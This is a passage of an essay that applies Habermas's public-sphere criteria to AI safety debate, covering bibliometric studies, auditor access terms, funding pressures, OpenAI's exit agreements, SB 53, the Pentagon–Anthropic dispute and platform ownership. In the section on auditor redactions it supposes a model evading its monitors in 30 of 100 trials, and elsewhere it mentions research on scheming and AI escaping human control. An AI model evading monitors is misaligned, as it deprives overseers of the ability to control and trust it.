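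Afterwards, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said that the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities of security, privacy and safeguards. She may have been sincere, but a finding that a company already agrees with cannot show whether deliberation changes what the company does. A finding that would cost a sponsor money to act on, followed by a published decision, would be much better evidence. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, took a similar view two months before the forum. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025), she wrote that voluntary experiments "aren't enough" and that policymakers could create frameworks to encourage public deliberation.

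### Two research communities

A research field's agenda emerges from what researchers choose to study, what funders pay for and what conferences accept, with no single organiser in charge. Critics have long complained that AI safety research, which concentrates on powerful systems and catastrophic risk, neglects AI ethics subjects such as discrimination, privacy and accountability. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model.

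Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They then mapped who had written papers with whom, counting only authors with at least two papers in the set.

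In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same community. Roytburg and Miller compared this result with networks in which they had shuffled the safety and ethics labels or rewired the links at random, and found that chance did not explain it. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the communities as fragile, because so many run through a few authors. The top 1% of authors, ranked by number of connections, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was 52.9% in the networks with shuffled labels. Most of this dependence therefore arises because a few people in any such network have very many co-authors, so it is weak evidence of a special problem between safety and ethics.

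The division may also be less sharp than 83.1% suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had keywords from both lists in their papers. A different list of keywords could change which group many of them fall into.

Even complete co-authorship data would not show whether the two sides debate, because people who disagree seldom write papers together but may still read and answer each other's work. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because citations are a noisy sign of how readers receive a paper, and they acknowledge that their method misses other kinds of exchange. For Habermas's purposes, it would be more informative to count how often safety and ethics researchers answer each other's criticism in their papers.

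*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,550 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. Researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Ethics researchers mostly address injustice and harms that have already occurred, while safety researchers try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. These results partly reflect how the papers were selected, since the ethics papers came from two conferences and the safety papers came largely from a list of laboratories and researchers.

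Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn against "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a venue but talk past one another on separate panels. The UN Dialogue could have led to this, since it put safe and trustworthy AI in one thematic group and human rights in another, and ran up to two discussions at once.

### What safety papers study

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined the field's content on a larger scale. The study, published in November 2026, covers 69,290 papers accepted for the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. In a second round, it removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers, and coded their methods.

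Safety grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Three subfields make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability with 35%, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) with 19%, and alignment training with 18%. The evidence in safety differs greatly from the evidence in ethics.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
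| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 11% of the safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva argues that the field treats harms to some people as catastrophes and harms to others as mere bias. The argument draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who held that modern Western thought mistakes the white bourgeois man for humanity as a whole.

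Part of this result follows from the definitions. Silva adopted a narrow definition of safety, taken from developers' frameworks for managing severe risks, and instructed the model to place most research on social bias under ethics. Silva acknowledges this and adds checks that do not depend on how the model sorted the papers. Of 254 papers that focused on race in either field, only three used the vocabulary of safety to describe racial harm. Some of the others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English.

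These checks make it hard to dismiss the separation as a product of the definitions, but they do not explain it. An author may write "fairness" instead of "safety" because reviewers expect it, because colleagues do, or because safety researchers have shown no interest. Silva's explanation also has to account for how rarely conference papers focus on the catastrophes that supposedly crowd out work on discrimination. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming or the control of AI systems that may be working against their users.

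The figure of 1.3% may understate how much work is done on these risks, because the study excludes workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work, and assigns each paper only one main subject. It also misses anything the abstract leaves out, so a paper that used human volunteers without mentioning them there would not count as a study of people.

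The sorting also has some error. A second language model's labels matched the first's fairly well on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people (kappa 0.70), but less well on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count (0.46). Where the labels differed, a human check supported the original in 73% of cases. Errors of this size could change the number of safety papers, but they are unlikely to close a tenfold gap in studies of people.

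### Why so few safety papers study people

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the reasons. It reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17 of them. Respondents from all the disciplines agreed that evidence from people is valuable, though those with a technical background tended to value it less. Respondents cited several obstacles to gathering it, including a lack of time, money and access to participants, doubts about the validity of such studies, and pressure from mentors and institutions. The survey recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, whose attendees are probably more sympathetic to this kind of work than the field at large.

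The survey and Silva's count don't show whether conferences reject such papers. If few people submit them, reviewers are not the main obstacle. ICLR publishes rejected submissions with their reviews, so a researcher could compare the acceptance rates of safety papers that study people and of those that test only models, and read the reviewers' reasons.

The choice of topics affects more than academic careers because, as Silva points out, developers' own frameworks have a similar scope. They mostly call for action when a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or could escape human control. Most set no threshold for discrimination, although Cohere's and the chip company NVIDIA's do cover it. Companies drew up these lists internally. There are arguments for reserving the strictest measures for risks that could kill many people, but Habermas's criterion of common concern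 requires that outsiders can hear those arguments and dispute the list.

### What auditors may see and publish

Most outsiders who want to dispute a developer's safety claims depend on the few auditors the developer lets in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic described new terms that gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

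| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff; other evaluators on lesser terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they see | Much of what an employee sees | What falls within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| What the company can do to a report | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

These terms improve on an audit the public never hears about. An auditor who sees internal work can find problems that no outsider would know to look for, and neither company has kept a general right to suppress a report. Anthropic's arrangement seems to give auditors wider access, while OpenAI's includes more organisations.

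Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. The comparison fits the staff's access but not their authority, because a bank examiner works for a public body and the bank must admit one. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their auditors, and an auditor that hopes to keep its access has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody pressures it. METR works with both companies, which lets it compare them, but if its staff overlook a type of failure at one, they may overlook it at the other.

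The effect of a redaction depends on what it removes. Suppose an auditor reports that a model evaded its monitors in 30 of 100 trials and describes how. Readers can still argue about whether 30% is acceptable if the company removes the description, but not if it removes the number as confidential. The word "narrow" in Anthropic's terms therefore matters, but readers of a redacted report cannot judge whether a cut was narrow.

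Delaying a report can be just as damaging as cutting text from it. A report on a model's dangers is most useful before the company releases the model, when critics can still argue for waiting. Three months later, the same report can inform only a debate about what went wrong. A delay may be justified while engineers fix the problem, as with other software flaws, so the fairest rule would limit the delay to the time the repair takes and require an explanation when the report appears.

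The agreed scope limits which questions an assessor can pursue as well as which facts it can see. An assessor whom OpenAI admits to study one type of failure may notice another and have no right to investigate it. Readers need to know the scope so that they don't assume the assessor found no risk where the report mentions none.

### Barriers that a forum can remove

Organisers could remove several of these barriers without anyone's permission. The UN Dialogue could reserve places for people without an affiliation, publish attendance by sector, and set aside time for replies to statements. Stanford could let participants add a question of their own, and could partner only with companies that agree to answer each finding in writing by a fixed date. Some companies might then decline, but the public could check whether the others kept their promise.

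Conferences could recruit reviewers qualified to judge research on people, and invite safety researchers to respond to ethics papers about their tools, and vice versa. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum could ask anyone who writes about an unreleased model to disclose who granted access, the agreed scope, and whether the developer cut or delayed anything. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, even though they still couldn't see it.

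A forum cannot remove other barriers by changing its rules. Organisers can pay some fares, but they cannot issue visas or give a worker paid leave. A conference can welcome studies of people but may be unable to fund them. Most importantly, no forum can make a developer open its models to critics the developer has not chosen. That requires either the developer's consent or a law that lets someone else appoint the auditors.

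## How funders, employers and governments limit what is said

A person who has seen a developer's models from the inside may not be free to talk about them. Habermas's criterion of disregard of status covers this case, because it holds that economic dependence and state power should have no influence on a discussion. Nearly everyone who works on AI safety full time depends on a company, a foundation or a government for a salary, a grant or a contract, so what matters is whether this dependence changes what people say. It can do so in three ways:

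- prohibition, when an employer or government forbids a statement, for example through a contract or a publication review
- selection, when whoever pays decides which questions researchers study, even if they can write freely about those questions
- self-censorship, when people say nothing because they expect a penalty or assume that nobody would let them publish.

Suppose an engineer suspects that a chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it. The company might block the engineer's paper or refuse to fund the study, or the engineer might never ask for permission or funding. The public learns nothing in any of these cases, but each leaves different evidence. Prohibition usually produces a document that can leak or end up in court. Selective funding becomes visible when someone counts papers by topic. Self-censorship leaves hardly any trace unless somebody describes it afterwards.

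### Company money and the choice of questions

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six leading American universities. It divides credit for joint papers according to each institution's share of the authors. On this count, the universities published 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the companies' papers received 119,845 citations and the universities' 78,858. In research on safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the universities.

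Citations measure attention rather than quality or agreement, and people who use a popular model cite the paper that introduced it. Google DeepMind accounts for 58% of the companies' citations. Still, a doctoral student looking for a topic will probably start with the papers that everyone else cites, so a few employers influence what people who don't work for them study.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect risks that appear once people use a product. They searched titles and abstracts for terms from high-risk areas such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They blame the neglect partly on commercial incentives, since records of how a product behaves in use can reveal faults for which the company may be liable.

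| Area | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 4 | 5 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 4 | 4 |

Companies devoted a much smaller share of their papers to medicine and misinformation than universities did, but twice the share to accuracy. This is consistent with companies choosing topics by commercial interest, because customers notice errors and stop paying. The neglect of persuasion and addictive features is harder to explain this way, since university researchers, who have no product to protect, wrote about them just as rarely. They may have lacked the data, because only the companies have complete records of what users ask and how the models answer. The numbers are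 small (six company papers and sixteen university papers on persuasion and related behaviour), and a keyword search misses papers that use other words.

The charge against the companies is less clear-cut because safety and reliability made up 16% of their research, compared with 12% at the universities. Strauss and colleagues also name a cause besides money, the belief that the greatest danger comes from the model itself becoming too capable. A researcher who holds that belief would choose the same topics without any pressure from an employer, so topic counts alone cannot separate the two causes.

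### Papers that acknowledge industry funding

A paper's title page lists the authors' employers, but not always who paid for the work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) therefore looked for funders in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and nonprofit bodies funded far more, about half of the papers published between 2018 and 2022.

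The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Funding type still accounts for less than 2% of the variation in citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between the two and take it to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation, but a correlation has to be squared to give that share.

They also describe industry-funded research as insular, because it cites other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than research in general does. They call this difference moderate, and their own results weaken the claim further. The same pattern was even stronger among publicly funded papers and papers with no funding, so researchers seem to cite work from their own circle whoever funds it.

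These figures set a lower limit on industry's role, since authors sometimes forget to name a funder and may not count free computing power or early access to a model as funding. They also end in 2022, just as ChatGPT made the field far more commercial. More importantly for Habermas's purposes, citations and acknowledgements do not show whether funding changed a paper's conclusions.

### What a conflict of interest shows

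The field with the most complete record of its authors' employers is language processing, which produced today's chatbots. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers from the field's main conferences, workshops and journals. They found that 27.65% of the papers had at least one author affiliated with a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. Only 2.68% were written entirely by company authors, so most papers with a company author were collaborations with universities or other institutions.

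Bosten and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest. They define a conflict as a relationship in which someone must exercise judgement on behalf of others but has an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. A person can have such an interest and never act on it, so the 27.65% measures exposure to a risk. They take no position on whether collaboration with industry is bad for the field.

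The reason for concern comes from other disciplines. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of medical research which found that studies paid for by drug companies tended to favour those companies' products. In nutrition science, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were about seven times as high in studies funded entirely by industry as in studies without industry money. Researchers in those fields could check whether conclusions varied with the funder by comparing many studies of similar products. Nobody seems to have made an equivalent comparison of AI safety papers, so these findings justify suspicion but do not show how large any bias in AI research is.

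Disclosure is the easiest remedy. When Bosten and Kleinberg wrote, the association that runs the main language conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, although many journals did. They proposed adding a statement or a checkbox to the submission form. This would reveal consultancies and grants that an affiliation does not show, but not the papers a company decided against writing.

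### Philanthropic money from a few donors

Many safety researchers left or avoided companies to escape commercial pressure, but nonprofits need money too. According to Transformer, American federal agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field rely on donors who worry about the risks of very powerful AI. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money.

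Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest of these funders. It began as a way for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna to give away their fortune. The magazine Transformer reported that Coefficient had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on the transition to transformative AI. Transformer disclosed in the same article that Coefficient is its main funder.

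That article argued that a small, closely connected community, including its funders, has too much influence over AI safety. Coefficient evidently did not stop Transformer from publishing it, which is evidence against prohibition in this instance but much weaker evidence against selection. A funder can let its grantees write whatever they like and still determine the field's direction by choosing whom to fund. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made a similar complaint about interpretability research. Transformer quotes him as calling the surge of interest in one branch of it "misguided" and attributing that interest to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Even if Hendrycks is wrong about the research, a young researcher who agrees with him has few other places to apply for money.

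A donor who understands the subject can support unpopular work years before a government agency would, and Coefficient's predecessor was an early funder of AI safety. But concentrated funding is a problem under Habermas's criterion because a group that depends on one foundation to survive has an obvious reason not to attack that foundation's priorities, even if the foundation would welcome the criticism.

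### Anthropic's founders and staff as future donors

The balance among donors may soon change. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven co-founders of Anthropic had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which Forbes then estimated at about $3.7 billion each. At that estimate, the pledges were worth roughly $21 billion, and one percent of that would match what Coefficient had given for work on transformative AI since January 2024, according to Transformer.

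The estimate was soon out of date. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that by August the net worth of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reached $15.5 billion, and Anthropic was aiming for a stock market listing at $2 trillion. More than 2,500 of its employees could benefit. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* quotes Amodei as saying that staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company is matching these donations.

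None of these pledges specifies how much will go to AI safety, and the sums depend on the share price. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, some grantees had to return grants from its Future Fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* includes the argument that donations from shares that Anthropic's staff had earned legitimately would not carry the same risk, even if the AI industry crashed.

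The risk to independence would remain. A nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models and is funded by gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff depends on the company for both access and money. A report that delayed one of Anthropic's models could lower the value of the donors' shares, which were meant to pay for the nonprofit's next project. The nonprofit's director could think of this without any donor mentioning it.

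Thousands of employees who each decide where to donate might support a wider range of work than one foundation does. But if most of them follow the advice of the same few grantmakers, the number of donors will grow without much change in what gets funded.

### Publication review at OpenAI

Restrictions are more direct inside companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and blog posts for anything that might make the company look bad. Most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, not the quality of the work. A former researcher said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would become than for claims about its downsides.

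A company's review of research before publication is compatible with free argument if it only corrects errors or removes hazardous details, but not if it holds good news to a lower standard. The published papers then give a distorted impression even if each is accurate. Suppose a company completes five reassuring studies and five alarming ones, and clears all the reassuring ones but only two of the alarming ones. A careful outside reader would conclude that the evidence was mostly reassuring.

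Review also leads to self-censorship. The former employee said it affected which projects people were willing to take on, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may never release. Even a complete list of rejections would understate the effect, because it would omit papers that people chose not to write.

These recollections of former staff cannot show how often OpenAI blocked or softened a paper, and they may not describe every period. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but thought this would be harder now. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The fall could reflect competition rather than a wish to hide bad news.

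### The 2024 dispute over leaving OpenAI

Until 2024, OpenAI also tried to control what people said after they left. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his equity was worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

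Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known of the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Within days, the company promised not to cancel vested equity and released former employees from the ban on criticism, except those whose agreements bound both sides.

Few cases violate Habermas's clause so plainly. OpenAI threatened former staff with financial loss if they criticised the company, and those who knew the most and had stayed the longest had the most to lose. Altman said the company had never carried out the threat, but such a threat works best when nobody tests it. Because the threat was secret, readers who noticed that former staff rarely criticised OpenAI could have taken this for approval.

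Caution persisted after the agreements ended. The former employee who described the review process spoke to Transformer anonymously because they were concerned about professional retaliation. Frontier developers, the nonprofits that test their models and the foundations that fund those nonprofits recruit from the same small group of people, so someone known for criticising one employer may worry about being hired by another.

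### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, limits such agreements. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a danger, or punish them for doing so. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

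The protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a problem by chance may not qualify. A catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The engineer worried about lonely users would probably not be protected under that definition, because the harm would be spread over many separate cases. Other laws do protect employees who report illegal conduct.

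SB 53 gives employees a safer way to raise an alarm but little new freedom to take part in the debate, because it protects reports to officials and managers, not articles or posts addressed to everyone. This is the law's most important limit for a public sphere. There are reasons for it, since a regulator can check a claim before it causes a panic and can keep the details of a dangerous capability secret. But other researchers cannot dispute a warning they never see, and an official who ignores one does not have to explain the decision in public.

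### The Pentagon and Anthropic

State pressure can affect companies as well as individuals. The Pentagon included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract in July 2025. Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted the armed forces to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February, and the next day Hegseth announced that he would exclude the company from the Pentagon's supply chain as a security risk.

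Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The courts disagreed about why the government had acted.

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures against Anthropic. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* quotes her finding that the Pentagon's own records listed the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for designating it a supply chain risk. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), which covers the July hearing in the case, calls the designation unprecedented. In August, Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). According to MeriTalk, her ruling also covered orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's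 products. She added that the Pentagon could still lawfully change suppliers.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one on 25 September. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The judges accepted that the constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but they found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. The Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its foundation. Negotiations had also continued after Amodei published a long article in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons. The penalty followed only when the company refused a contract term. The dissenting judge thought that the statute did not authorise the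 designation and did not decide the question of speech.

The majority's timeline is good evidence that general advocacy did not provoke the Pentagon. It is weaker evidence that public criticism during the dispute did not, because Anthropic refused the term and made its refusal public on the same day. A comparison with a supplier that had refused the same term in private would help to separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the publicity. The passage about the press in the Pentagon's records suggests that publicity mattered at least somewhat.

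Habermas's criteria do not require a government to buy from its critics, and a company bargaining over a contract is acting as a business, not as a member of the public. But other developers have to decide what to say before they know which court was right, and a cautious company may keep its objections private. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the court probably would.

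### The reported request to pause cryptography research

A request can restrict speech without any law or penalty. On 3 December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The story, summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The NSA reportedly also wanted any further work to stay within a small team that coordinated with it.

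Two days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention a request to pause, but endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

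*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the labs to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them had complied. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), so what the agency asked for is still uncertain.

Withholding the methods is easy to defend, because the public can debate how quickly to replace the old encryption without knowing how to break it. The companies also publicly disagreed with the reported pause, in a statement that the White House shared, so if they were under pressure, it did not silence them completely.

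VandeHei's other claim raises a more serious objection. He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, and that this resembles "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei approves of how the government handled the encryption problem. But if his account is right, the government has kept secret both the technical findings and the rules for these decisions. This would not meet Dennis Thompson's condition for legitimate secrecy, that the public can debate the decision to allow it. A developer's employees could not say that the government had stopped a model, and critics who thought the government too strict or too lenient would not know it had made a decision.

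### What only company researchers can report

Defenders of company research can reply, with good reason, that understanding how a model behaves in use requires records of users' conversations, reports of failures and the results of internal tests, and that only the developer has all of them. A forum that dismissed company researchers because of their employer would lose this evidence and break the rule of disregarding status.

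Company researchers do sometimes publish findings that are awkward for their employer. In a March 2025 report on misuse, which Strauss and colleagues discuss, Anthropic described how people had used Claude to commit recruitment fraud, develop malware, collect stolen passwords and run networks of fake accounts in political campaigns. It also expected such abuse to grow as AI agents improved. No outsider could have compiled this report, and a company that sells AI agents does not obviously gain by telling customers that criminals use them.

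The joint statement on cryptography is a more recent example. Outsiders could not learn what unreleased models had found. The companies also admitted that their own systems needed new encryption, which they aim to finish installing in the first half of 2027. This case is less clear-cut because rumours were already circulating, the NSA had issued a warning three days earlier, and the statement advertised how capable the companies' models had become.

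These examples show that companies sometimes publish unflattering findings, but not that such findings are as likely to be published as favourable ones. Strauss and colleagues point out that developers' occasional disclosures are mostly about malicious users and contain little about harm from ordinary commercial use. A company can more easily report that a criminal abused its product than that the product harmed a customer who used it as intended. If a company published a study of harm from intended use before releasing a product, and delayed the release as a result, that would be stronger evidence of independence.

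### How to tell dependence from bias

Researchers could test for bias by comparing what authors publish before and after they join a company, as Bosten and Kleinberg suggest. Someone who changes employer may also gain new data and colleagues, so a change of topic would prove little. Stronger evidence would be the same person becoming less willing to report bad results on the same subject, while similar researchers who stayed at universities did not. Studying people who leave companies would provide a useful check, since any effect should reverse.

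Bias in conclusions is easiest to detect when everyone has the same evidence. A developer could give its own team and an independent one the same model, records and questions, after both had registered how they would interpret the results. If the developer's team consistently reached milder conclusions, its judgement would be in doubt. If both teams agreed, but the developer's researchers had never chosen to ask those questions themselves, the problem would be in which questions they choose to study. Funding from another source to study the missing questions can correct that problem, which disclosure forms cannot do.

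A foundation could open its records of applications it narrowly accepted or rejected to help test whether its grants influence what recipients say. The two groups of applicants should be similar on average. If recipients later moved towards the foundation's preferred topics or stopped criticising its views, and rejected applicants did not, the grants would be the likely cause.

Measuring how often employers prohibit publication mostly requires keeping records. Developers could publish how many papers their staff submitted for internal review each year, how many the company blocked, delayed or changed, and whether the reason was safety, competition or reputation. An independent reviewer would have to check a sample of the cases, as with closed discussions of hazards.

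Self-censorship is the hardest to measure, but OpenAI created a rough experiment in 2024 when it released former employees from non-disparagement agreements. A researcher could count public criticism by these former employees before and after the release, and compare the change with that among former employees of other developers to account for growing interest in AI. A sharp rise only among OpenAI's former staff would suggest that the agreements had kept people quiet. If there was no rise, they may have had nothing to add, or they may have feared for their next job.

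SB 53 will provide another figure, because the Attorney General must report each year from 2027, in anonymised form, on disclosures from employees. A low total would be ambiguous for the same reason, so it would need to be read alongside anonymous surveys on whether staff have ever held back a safety concern and what they thought would happen if they raised it.

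## What changes when a company owns the place of debate

A company can silence its own staff, but if it owns the place of debate, it also has power over everyone else who uses it. It can keep people out, or let them speak and make sure that hardly anyone sees what they say. If the company also builds AI models, it can use these powers in arguments about its own products. A company-owned platform might therefore fail Habermas's test however well its users behave, and much of the argument for this comes from Habermas himself.

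### From debating culture to consuming it

The later chapters of *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* describe how a public that debated culture became one that consumed it. In the eighteenth century, books and music were sold through the market without it determining their content, and people discussed them for free. Later, publishers and broadcasters designed works to sell, and sold discussion too, as panel shows and staged debates. Habermas complained that "the conversation itself is administered". He thought such debates calmed people and gave them a substitute for action.

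Newspapers changed in a similar way. The earliest were small businesses that sold news. Scholars and writers then founded journals to spread their ideas, often at a loss. Publishers gradually took over the business side but still left editors free. From the 1830s, advertising let publishers in Britain, France and the United States cut their prices and reach far more readers. Better printing machines and the telegraph raised the capital a newspaper needed. By the 1870s, publishers were appointing editors they expected to follow instructions. In Habermas's words, the press became "the gate through which privileged private interests invaded the public sphere".

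This history weakens the familiar argument that private ownership protects the press from the state. Private owners did protect it while the state was the main threat to criticism, but private ownership itself became a threat once a few large firms dominated the press. Habermas points out that Britain, France and Germany gave radio and television to public or semi-public corporations for this reason, while the United States left them to business.

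Habermas called the result "refeudalization". A feudal lord displayed his power to people who were expected to admire it. In modern public relations, a company presents its private interest as the public interest and hopes for goodwill instead of questions. A developer fits this description if it announces a safety promise at a staged event and takes no questions, but not if it publishes its tests and answers critics.

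The argument applies more strongly to commercial platforms than it did to newspapers. Newspapers sold their own articles, which readers discussed elsewhere for free, whereas a platform sells advertising alongside the discussion itself. The company now makes money from the kind of conversation that Habermas thought was once outside the market.

However, Habermas later recognised that his account of decline was too pessimistic about people's ability to resist what the media offered them. According to Trenz (2023), in *The theory of the public sphere as a cognitive theory*, he acknowledged in a 1990 preface how much the account had been influenced by Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, philosophers who saw mass culture as an industry that made its audience passive. Commercial ownership gives a company the means and a motive to distort debate, but it takes evidence to show whether the company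 succeeds.

### Platforms without editors

In an essay published in English in 2022, Habermas updated his account. Journalists in the older media select and check what they publish, and their employers are responsible for it. Platforms let every user be an author, and the companies that run them act as intermediaries "without responsibility". He compared this change to the invention of printing, which made everyone a potential reader long before everyone could read. People have not yet learned to be authors, and many withdraw into groups that confirm what they already believe.

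Platforms also earn money differently from newspapers, which sell space next to their articles. A platform collects data on its users and sells advertisers the chance to target them individually. Habermas wanted platforms to be liable for false information, as newspapers and broadcasters are, even when the platforms neither wrote nor edited it. He rejected competition law as the main remedy.

Some of this is conjecture, as Habermas acknowledged. He had figures on media use, including a fall in the reach of printed newspapers and magazines in Germany from 60% in 2005 to 22% in 2020, but no direct measure of the quality of debate. He offered only a hypothesis that social media change how people see the public sphere.

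In *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere?*, the sociologist Simon Susen (2023) accepts that the change is major but argues that its significance "should not be overstated". Older media manipulated opinion too, and people who face discrimination have often found newer media more inclusive because they can reach others in the same position. Susen also objects that platforms do filter what people post. They remove some material automatically and can ban and readmit users, as happened with Donald Trump.

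The objection about filtering corrects Habermas, but it strengthens the case against owners, because a company that did nothing to posts would have little power over the debate. Habermas is inconsistent on this point in his essay. He states that platforms do not select content, and later describes them as steered by algorithms that are far from neutral.

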